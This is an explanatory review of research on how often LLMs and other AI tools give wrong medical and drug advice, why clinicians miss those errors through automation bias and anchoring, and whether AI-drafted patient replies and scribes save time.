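*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT with physicians on 70 real questions about drug treatment. Almost all came from physicians who had asked Hannover Medical School's drug information service for help in 2023. The service had answered each question, and a senior physician had approved each answer. The researchers put the same questions, in German, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three doctors looked for wrong information in both sets of answers.

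| Evaluator | ChatGPT answers with wrong information | Physicians' answers with wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with 1 year of experience | 32 (46%) | 4 (6%) |
| Resident with 4 years of experience | 23 (33%) | 5 (7%) |
| Clinical pharmacologist with 23 years of experience | 39 (56%) | 12 (17%) |

ChatGPT's worst mistakes were basic. It described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The physicians' worst mistakes were omissions, such as not mentioning that two of a patient's drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The evaluators recognized nearly every ChatGPT answer as AI-written, which may have made them judge those answers more harshly.

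GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current tools. The evaluators disagreed about the same 70 ChatGPT answers, and the resident with four years of experience marked 16 fewer as wrong than the pharmacologist did. If the pharmacologist was right, a doctor without specialist training could miss many errors in drug advice. Experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because the less experienced resident marked more answers as wrong than the more experienced one.

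Normand and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, a newer model that OpenAI released in August 2025. They gave it the coded health records of 277 patients in northwest England and asked it to find medication problems and propose fixes. A clinician with expertise in medication safety graded its output. The researchers had deliberately included many high-risk patients, and 206 of the 277 had a problem that needed action.

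The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of them, and for 71 of those 121 it also proposed a fully correct fix. It wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71 patients, who needed no change. Its output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (47%). It did worse on patients who took many drugs, who have the most to gain from a review.

Only 25 of the 178 failures (14%) were factual mistakes, such as claiming that a brand of heart drug contained a blood thinner. In the rest, the pharmacology was mostly right, but the advice didn't suit the patient or how care works in practice. For example, the model flagged that a patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a risky combination, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The reviewer objected that this could bring back a serious illness and that the patient's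 specialist should decide. A clinician who checked a drug reference would find the interaction confirmed, which could make the bad advice seem more convincing.

The researchers estimated that 92% of these failures would cause no harm or only mild harm if someone followed the advice without checking it. One, an instruction to stop a drug that was controlling a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. The model had no access to free-text notes or drug references, and a system with access to them would probably have avoided some of the failures.

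In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Depending on the system, following its plan could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Tools that search medical references before answering had the lowest rates. The plans covered tests, referrals and follow-up as well as drugs, so these are not error rates for drug advice alone.

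A dangerous drug suggestion can look reasonable. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma wanted to continue nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, after a severe reaction to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's suggestion was to go ahead with a slower infusion, drugs to prevent another reaction and close monitoring. GPT-5.5's suggestion was to hold the next dose and involve the oncologist, because guidance is to stop the drug after a reaction that severe. A doctor who didn't know the guidance could easily approve the Gemini plan, because it follows the patient's wishes and includes sensible precautions.

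### Physicians who saw a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians resist wrong answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, many of them about diagnosis or treatment. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, an LLM-based assistant, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

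The researchers used CORA's real answers instead of planting errors. Some of these answers were wrong, which the researchers did not tell the physicians when inviting them.

On average, CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%) and gave it up in the other 17.

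The published counts also show that, across all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physicians were right in 48 before seeing its answer and in 31 afterward. They corrected none of their 44 initially wrong answers, which is unsurprising, since CORA gave them no reason to look for the right ones.

The cited passages strongly affected whether physicians kept their own right answer when CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. These groups are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed convincing, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

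Physicians in a clinic might do worse. The experiment required participants to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's and to examine every source, while a doctor reviewing a suggested prescription may do neither. But a doctor can look things up or ask a colleague, which the study did not allow. The 65% figure also combines treatment questions with other kinds, so the rate at which physicians resist wrong drug advice could be higher or lower.

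The grading in Normand's study suggests that even an expert whose only task was to find the model's mistakes was influenced by its answers. The clinician saw the model's output while deciding whether each patient needed a change, and agreed with it on that question for 95.7% of patients. But the researchers often got a different answer when they ran the model again on the same patient, and they calculated that a reviewer unaffected by the output would have agreed with it for at most about 88%.

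Physicians don't copy everything an LLM suggests. In a randomized study by Wu and colleagues, 101 US physicians wrote plans for some of the Stanford cases, and those with access to GPT-5.4 or other AI tools wrote better ones. However, they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. The researchers scored whole plans, so the results don't show how often physicians rejected a harmful suggestion, and leaving out good advice doesn't show that they can recognize bad advice.

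### When patients' recoveries contradicted the AI

A doctor who follows bad advice might still learn from how patients respond. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, July 2026). The AI in these experiments was not an LLM. The physicians believed it had classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a treatment, but the labels were meaningless.

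Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, half with each label. For each patient, they decided whether to give an experimental drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, they rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). The label did not affect any patient's chance of recovery.

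| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating of the drug for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
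| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone, but physicians gave it much less often to patients labeled "lowly sensitive". The average physician left about 13 of these 30 patients untreated. Treating all 30 would have led to six or seven more recoveries.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but the physicians still rated it as moderately effective. They had chosen to treat most of their patients, which made the drug's failure hard to see. The average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, which looks like success. To see that the drug was useless, the physician had to compare the treated patients with the six or seven untreated ones, of whom four or five also recovered.

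In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also asked physicians about their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither measure predicted how much the labels affected their prescribing, so a doctor who is skeptical of AI in general may still follow its advice.

The physicians may have been reasonable to trust the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. The experiments also had no group that saw labels from a human expert, so they can't rule out that physicians might trust a colleague's labels just as much. The ratings are harder to excuse, because they came after contrary evidence from 60 patients.

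If doctors respond to an LLM's drug advice in the same way, they could keep following a bad recommendation even when the results contradict it. This is an inference from a simplified task, but feedback is weaker in real clinics than it was in the experiment, because patients recover over weeks, for many reasons, and some never come back.

### Earlier experiments with wrong prescribing advice

Researchers tested this kind of reliance on prescribing software before LLMs existed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribed for nine invented patients. They chose from a list of drugs for each patient, and every list included one drug that the patient should not receive.

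The software gave no alerts for some patients and correctly warned about the dangerous drug for others. For the rest, it did not warn about the dangerous drug and falsely warned about a safe one.

| Alerts | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The correct alerts prevented most errors, but students who saw wrong alerts did much worse than students who saw no alerts. They could open a trusted drug reference with one click, and the researchers had told them the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Practicing doctors know more about drugs and might do better, but Lyell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing answers to wrong ones after seeing incorrect computer advice.

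*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, cites a study of real patients whose ECGs were misread by a computer as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners.

The missing warnings may be the closest parallel to LLM advice, because more than 80% of the severe errors in the Stanford cases were omissions. If a plan looks thorough but doesn't mention a drug interaction, a doctor may assume there isn't one, as many of the students did when no alert appeared.

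### Do alerts and pharmacists catch what the clinician misses?

When a clinician enters a drug order, the EHR usually checks it for interactions, allergies and unusual doses. Clinicians dismiss most of these alerts. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

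Many of those overrides were probably sensible. Itching and nausea were among the most common recorded reactions, and a patient may need a drug despite them. At one hospital in the review, clinicians received 48 alerts per admission, and 92% were clinically insignificant. But a clinician who dismisses dozens of useless warnings can easily dismiss an important one too.

Clinicians take some alerts more seriously than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that they overrode only 37% of alerts that a patient's genes made certain painkillers risky. The alert's design also matters. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while its warnings stopped 54.2% and its reminders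 stopped about 1%.

None of these figures are for orders that began as LLM suggestions. Clinicians might override more alerts on those orders because the LLM has already given them a reason to prescribe the drug, but that is a guess.

A pharmacist's check is more flexible, but pharmacists also miss errors. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented hospital cases, most with ten or more drug orders. Six pharmacists found 46% of the errors on their own and 61% with an LLM's help, though the difference could be due to chance. The planted errors were ordinary prescribing errors, not bad LLM suggestions, and the LLM made its own mistakes without any being planted.

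With the LLM's help, the pharmacists found fewer of the dosing errors (43%, down from 52%). So an LLM could weaken the pharmacist's check on the kinds of error it handles badly. If the prescriber and the pharmacist used the same model, it could mislead them both in the same way.

Pharmacists seem to look harder when AI advice is wrong, at least in a simple visual task. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tracked the eyes of 30 pharmacists as they compared photos of dispensed pills with reference photos. An image-recognition system, not an LLM, advised them on whether the pills matched. When its advice was wrong, they spent longer looking at the photos. Pharmacists have no such reference photo when they check whether the right drug was chosen.

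Drug alerts and pharmacist checks are only partly independent of the LLM and the clinician. Alerts usually rely on a separate drug database, so they don't share an LLM's errors about what a drug contains. But the LLM, the alerts and the pharmacist may all rely on the same patient record. If that record omits an allergy, all three can miss the danger.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an LLM makes 100 wrong drug suggestions. Clinicians reject 60 and pharmacists catch half of the remaining 40, so 20 reach patients. Now suppose that 15 of the 100 are wrong because of an allergy missing from the record, so neither clinicians nor pharmacists can catch them. With the same detection rates for the other 85, clinicians reject 51 and pharmacists catch 17 of the remaining 34. The other 17 and the 15 allergy errors all reach patients, for a total of 32 instead of 20.

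Alerts and pharmacists also mostly check drugs that someone has ordered. In several of Normand's cases, the LLM did not point out that a patient on methotrexate was not taking folic acid, which reduces methotrexate's side effects. If the clinician misses this too, there is no folic acid order to trigger an alert or reach a pharmacist. A pharmacist who reviews the patient's whole medication list could still notice the omission.

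## Why do trained clinicians miss errors?

A suggestion tends to pull people's judgment toward it, and rare errors and missing facts are hard to watch for. In experiments, physicians who had time to think and training in the weaknesses of AI still did worse when its advice was wrong, so overwork is only part of the explanation. Time pressure probably adds to these problems, though the experiments that varied it had mixed results.

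### Forty-four physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June 20 to August 15, 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, in person or by video call. They could use conventional references and, if they wished, read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the researchers wanted subtle, clinically important errors that a trained doctor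 should be able to identify.

For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. The top diagnosis was worth up to 18 points and every other item at most one point, so a physician who chose the wrong diagnosis lost many points. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

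| | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Average accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The two groups' average reasoning scores differ by 11.6 points, and 14.0 is the estimate of that difference from the researchers' statistical model. Both figures average over all six cases, although only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the faulty advice.

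These physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and no patients waiting. They also knew from their course that LLMs make mistakes. General warnings about AI are therefore unlikely to be enough. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific reminder to be careful.

### Would a colleague's bad advice do the same?

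Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias (too much trust in a machine). Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) replied that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, which could mislead a physician whatever its source.

Researchers could settle this by giving a third group the same faulty recommendations, word for word, but telling them that an experienced colleague had written them. If this group also scored about 73%, the wrong information would explain the result. If it scored clearly higher, the physicians in the original trial must have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

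Qazi and colleagues compared faulty advice with good advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from faulty advice with the loss of help from good advice. A fourth group with no advice would also help separate the two effects. If physicians scored 75% on their own (an invented figure), good advice would have added about ten points and faulty advice would have taken away about two.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran an experiment similar to the one with the third group. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers told half of the participants that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came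 from an experienced radiologist.

Both groups of physicians were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. Similarly, in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict how much its labels influenced them.

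This result favors Zwaan's reading, but a follow-up complicates it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the same materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as AI. The results may differ because physicians in the first experiment saw the supposed AI make mistakes, which people forgive less readily in a machine than in a person. Most drafts in a clinic have no serious errors, so clinicians may be closer to the second situation, in which the AI label increased reliance.

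How to prevent missed errors depends on which explanation is right. If clinicians trust AI too much, teaching them about its weaknesses should help. But if any plausible suggestion misleads them, they need a way to reach their own view or check the facts independently.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

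Clinicians also vary widely in how well they catch wrong advice. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times. Each radiologist saw only two such cases, so luck accounts for some of this spread. Some would also have misread those X-rays without any advice.

Clinicians can also give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. This is compatible with the other results, because a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad will follow some of the bad and ignore some of the good. A general change in how much they trust the AI will reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

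### Seeing the answer first

People who estimate a quantity tend to stay close to the first figure they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A draft could have the same effect on a clinician who reads it before forming a view.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues at Columbia University, 2025) tested whether it matters when physicians see an AI's diagnosis. Each of 153 primary care physicians viewed 12 photos of skin conditions and gave up to three possible diagnoses for each. An image-recognition model also suggested a diagnosis, which was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only the model's answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar photos or an explanation written by an LLM. Half of the physicians committed to their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and half saw the model's first.

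The researchers called a physician "deferential" if they were correct only on photos where the AI was also correct. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 points, when the answer came with an LLM's explanation. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes the deference in that group as particularly strong.

This result rests on small groups. The 153 physicians were split between eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to roughly four people. Order also made no difference to the physicians' final accuracy. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, which Stanford University lists among its publications, contains only the more cautious claim that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

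Xu and colleagues also report that wrong AI answers barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, and Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), describes the clinicians as having caught the AI's errors. But the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because the task was so hard that their first choice without AI was right only 11.5% of the time. This difficulty also weakens the definition of deferential, since a physician who has no idea what a photo shows will look deferential even without following the AI.

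Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull of a suggestion more directly. They asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. A simple formula describes how someone might combine the two:

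final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

Here w is the weight given to the AI, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (copied). The researchers fitted a similar model and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the person's own earlier estimate. The AI's estimate still influenced people when it was poor, but less strongly.

An invented case shows how this can produce an error. Laboratories need at least 25% tumor cells for one kind of DNA test. Suppose a sample has 20%, which the pathologist estimates correctly, but the AI's estimate is 40%. If the pathologist gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, the final estimate is 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. Moving partway toward a second opinion is often sensible, but here it leads the pathologist to accept a sample with too few tumor cells. The test could then miss a mutation that affects the patient's treatment.

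In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), someone switched from the right side of the 25% line to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In another 29, the AI's estimate moved someone from the wrong side to the right one. Some of these people might have switched anyway, because estimates near the line can shift from one day to the next. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so it's unclear how many would have.

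In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the edited replies to cancer patients showed a similar pull toward GPT-4's drafts. A clinician usually sees a drafted portal reply before working out an answer, but has already examined the patient and formed an opinion before checking a visit note. Anchoring is therefore probably a bigger danger for messages than for visit notes, and also for drug suggestions that arrive before the clinician has chosen a drug.

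### Does fluent writing hide errors?

Readers often use the quality of the writing as a clue to the quality of the thinking. A colleague who writes a muddled note may well have been careless about its contents. LLMs remove this clue because they write equally smoothly whether the facts are right or wrong.

This is a reasonable explanation for missed errors, but the evidence for it comes mostly from people without medical training. In a companion experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public whether photos showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and seeing it with an LLM's explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points. When the AI was right, the explanation helped them more than the answer alone did, even if dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. Digital Health Insights reports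 another experiment in which lay readers preferred AI answers to doctors' answers even when the AI's guidance was wrong.

The same kind of explanation, however, helped the primary care physicians less than the bare answer did, though their confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw the explanation than when they worked without AI. Xu suggests that physicians compare an explanation with what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion. If so, fluent text should persuade doctors most when they ask about something unfamiliar. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias worse. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts and comparing how many they catch.

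### Hits, misses and false alarms

If a draft contains an error, the reviewer either flags it (a hit) or lets it through (a miss). If the draft is correct, the reviewer either accepts it or raises a false alarm, perhaps by opening the chart to check a dose that turns out to be right. The detection rate is calculated only from hits and misses, but false alarms also matter because they take up the reviewer's time.

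No reviewer can investigate every sentence, so each needs some threshold of suspicion for stopping to check. A low threshold catches more errors and causes more false alarms. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, gives the best threshold. The reviewer should stop when:

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a draft is to look this suspicious if it contains an error than if it doesn't, and p is the share of drafts that contain an error. As errors become rarer, (1 − p) / p grows, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence of an error to justify stopping.

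The table gives an invented example. A miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, and the reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong drafts in every row. (Suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of draft, and the two curves are two standard deviations apart.)

| Drafts with an error | Likelihood ratio needed to stop | Detection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts | False alarms per 1,000 drafts |
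|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.23 | 96% | 13 | 275 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 75% | 12 | 89 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 44% | 6 | 16 |

When the share of faulty drafts falls from 30% to 5%, the number of missed errors hardly changes, because the reviewer checks less. The reviewer does this to make the best use of limited time, not out of fatigue or laziness.

Real reviewers also don't know how common errors are. They judge this from the errors they notice, so someone who misses most of them will think the drafts are better than they are. That reviewer will then raise their threshold for flagging an error too far and miss even more.

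Experiments may make clinicians look better at catching errors than they are at work, because errors are more common in the experiments. A quarter of the suggestions in Gaube's study were wrong, as were 30% of those in Dratsch's after the opening run and half of those in Qazi's faulty-advice group. At UC Davis, physicians found a serious error in about one draft in twenty. None of the three experiments varied how common errors were, so they can't show how much detection falls when errors are rare.

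Attention can also fade during a long run of correct drafts. Unlike a higher threshold, this makes the reviewer worse at telling correct drafts from incorrect ones, so deciding to be more suspicious won't fully fix it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a related effect, in which people mentally hand a task to a machine and become less watchful than if they did it alone.

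An experiment with prescribing software supports this last idea. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi (2019) found that people checked the safety of their prescriptions less when they had the software's help. When the software was wrong, those who checked less made more prescribing errors. The software offered warnings rather than drafts, but a clinician who expects a draft to be right has the same reason not to check the chart.

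### Nothing to notice

This explanation does not easily cover omissions, because a reviewer can be suspicious only of something they see. The Bactrim reply contains no sentence that would raise suspicion, however low the reviewer's threshold.

People can also take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Many of the medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues seem to have done this when the software didn't flag the dangerous drug. Unlike Qazi's trial, that experiment included a group that received no advice, and the students did worse with faulty alerts than with no alerts.

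Still, omissions may not always be harder to catch than false statements. In Biro's study of portal messages, as Fox describes it, physicians noticed both about equally often. This may be because the patient's message is on the screen and lists the questions the reply has to answer. A visit note has no such list beside it, so the result may not hold for AI scribes.

### Is overwork to blame?

Most of the evidence above comes from people who were not at work. Qazi's physicians attended a scheduled session, Rosbach's pathology staff were volunteers, and Gaube's and Xu's physicians took part online. None of them had a full clinic or a crowded inbox during the test. Their mistakes show that clinicians can miss errors without being overworked, but these studies did not measure how many more they miss when they are.

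Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure by giving people a 10-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, the AI's weight in the final estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48. However, people followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times out of 280 in each condition. The wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

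*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar pattern outside medicine. People under the greatest time pressure followed a face recognition system more often, but were not significantly more likely to accept its errors. But the system misled people in few cases in both experiments, so a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is also a poor substitute for a clinic's workload, since clinicians are usually short of time from having too many cases. Interruptions are another part of a normal working day, but when Lyell and colleagues tested them, they did not make the medical students more likely to follow the software's mistakes.

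Time pressure has a clearer effect on looking things up. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered 16 clinical questions, first from memory without a time limit and then with a tool for searching the medical literature. With the tool, the share of correct answers rose from 36.1% to 64.7% among those under low time pressure, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% among those under high time pressure. A clinician who wants to verify a drug suggestion has to do the same kind of search, although the people in this study were not reviewing drafts.

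Less time also makes clinicians' own judgment worse. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without time constraints and 49.6% with them. This evidence is indirect because the residents had no AI drafts to review. But a reviewer whose own answer is more often wrong has a weaker basis for rejecting the AI's.

None of these experiments varied fatigue. The registration of Qazi's trial lists fatigue, time constraints and financial pressure to work quickly among the likely causes of automation bias, but the researchers did not test any of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* quotes an editorial saying that the time pressure many clinicians face is likely to compound such errors. This is plausible, but the accompanying study did not measure it.

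Clinicians may also be more careful with real patients than with invented ones. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in working clinics, where some physicians received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. The researchers could not reliably tell these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as evidence that physicians did not directly copy the chatbot. But the trial did not test whether physicians catch a wrong assessment, and physicians may treat a chatbot's advice before a visit differently from a finished note that needs only their signature.

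## Does reviewing drafts save time or add work?

AI-drafted replies to patients have saved clinicians little or no time in most studies, because reading the drafts takes up most of the time saved on writing. AI scribes save more time. In the largest comparison, clinicians who had one spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patients. Many clinicians report more relief than we would expect from these time savings. But the studies didn't measure how carefully clinicians checked the drafts, so some of the saved time may come from checking less carefully.

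### Early trials of drafted messages

In Stanford's 2023 pilot, 162 clinicians had AI-drafted replies available for five weeks. They spent about as long reading messages and writing replies as in an earlier five-week period. However, among the 73 who answered surveys before and after, the average task-load score fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, even though clinicians used only about a fifth of the available drafts.

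*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a more controlled test at the University of California, San Diego that summer. The researchers gave drafts to 52 volunteer physicians, half of them randomly chosen to start three weeks later. Another 70 physicians without drafts served as a comparison. The researchers designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages.

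| Measure | Change with drafts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening the message to starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time from starting the reply to sending it | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

Physicians spent only a few seconds longer reading each message. In the group that started first, the median rose from 26 to 31 seconds. The physicians also sent longer replies, which some patients may appreciate, without spending more time writing them.

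One example shows why a draft may save little writing. A patient's knee pain had improved, but their elbow hurt. The draft suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found a similar trade-off at the Dutch hospital. The table gives median times in seconds. (The medians for the two steps don't add up to the median total.)

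| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing and editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept less than a tenth | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Started from the draft, kept a tenth or more | 53 | 74 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft wrote faster but started later. The four-second difference in total time could easily be due to chance. They also chose when to use the draft, so they may have used it for easier messages.

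### A small gain at NYU

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a later study at a New York health system, found that drafts cut the time staff took to respond by 6.76%. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds, which implies that a response normally took about five minutes.

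Time spent reading unused drafts could cancel this gain. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, and the researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. If a message takes 15 seconds to read, for example, the draft adds about 20 seconds, so reading one draft without using it cancels the time saved by using another. Staff may have learned to skip drafts they didn't need, but the researchers couldn't tell from the activity logs.

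Better instructions for the model helped somewhat. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the team revised the instructions. A scoping review of patient portals by Guo and colleagues included 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In those studies, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

### How Dartmouth researchers estimated editing

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth tried to estimate how much editing a draft would need without asking clinicians to edit it. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message:

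1. A clinician replies to a patient's message. Separately, an LLM drafts a reply from the message and a summary of the patient's chart.
2. Software splits the clinician's reply into sentences. For each one, a second model, called the judge, looks in the draft for text with the same meaning that the clinician would not have to rewrite. If it finds some, the sentence counts as a match. If not, it counts as an expected addition.
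3. The software removes the matching text from the draft and counts each remaining sentence as an expected deletion.

The researchers then calculate three scores:

precision = matches / (matches + deletions)

recall = matches / (matches + additions)

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers. Edit-F1 combines them into a score from 0 (nothing in the draft is usable) to 1 (the draft needs no changes).

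If a clinician's reply has five sentences, the draft has eight, and two match, the clinician would need to add three sentences and delete six. Precision is 2/8, recall is 2/5, and edit-F1 is about 0.31.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in the study, 0.26 on 100 partly synthetic messages. Its prompt described eight kinds of content that a good reply may need, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and a backup plan. With a plain prompt, Gemini scored 0.23 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.25.

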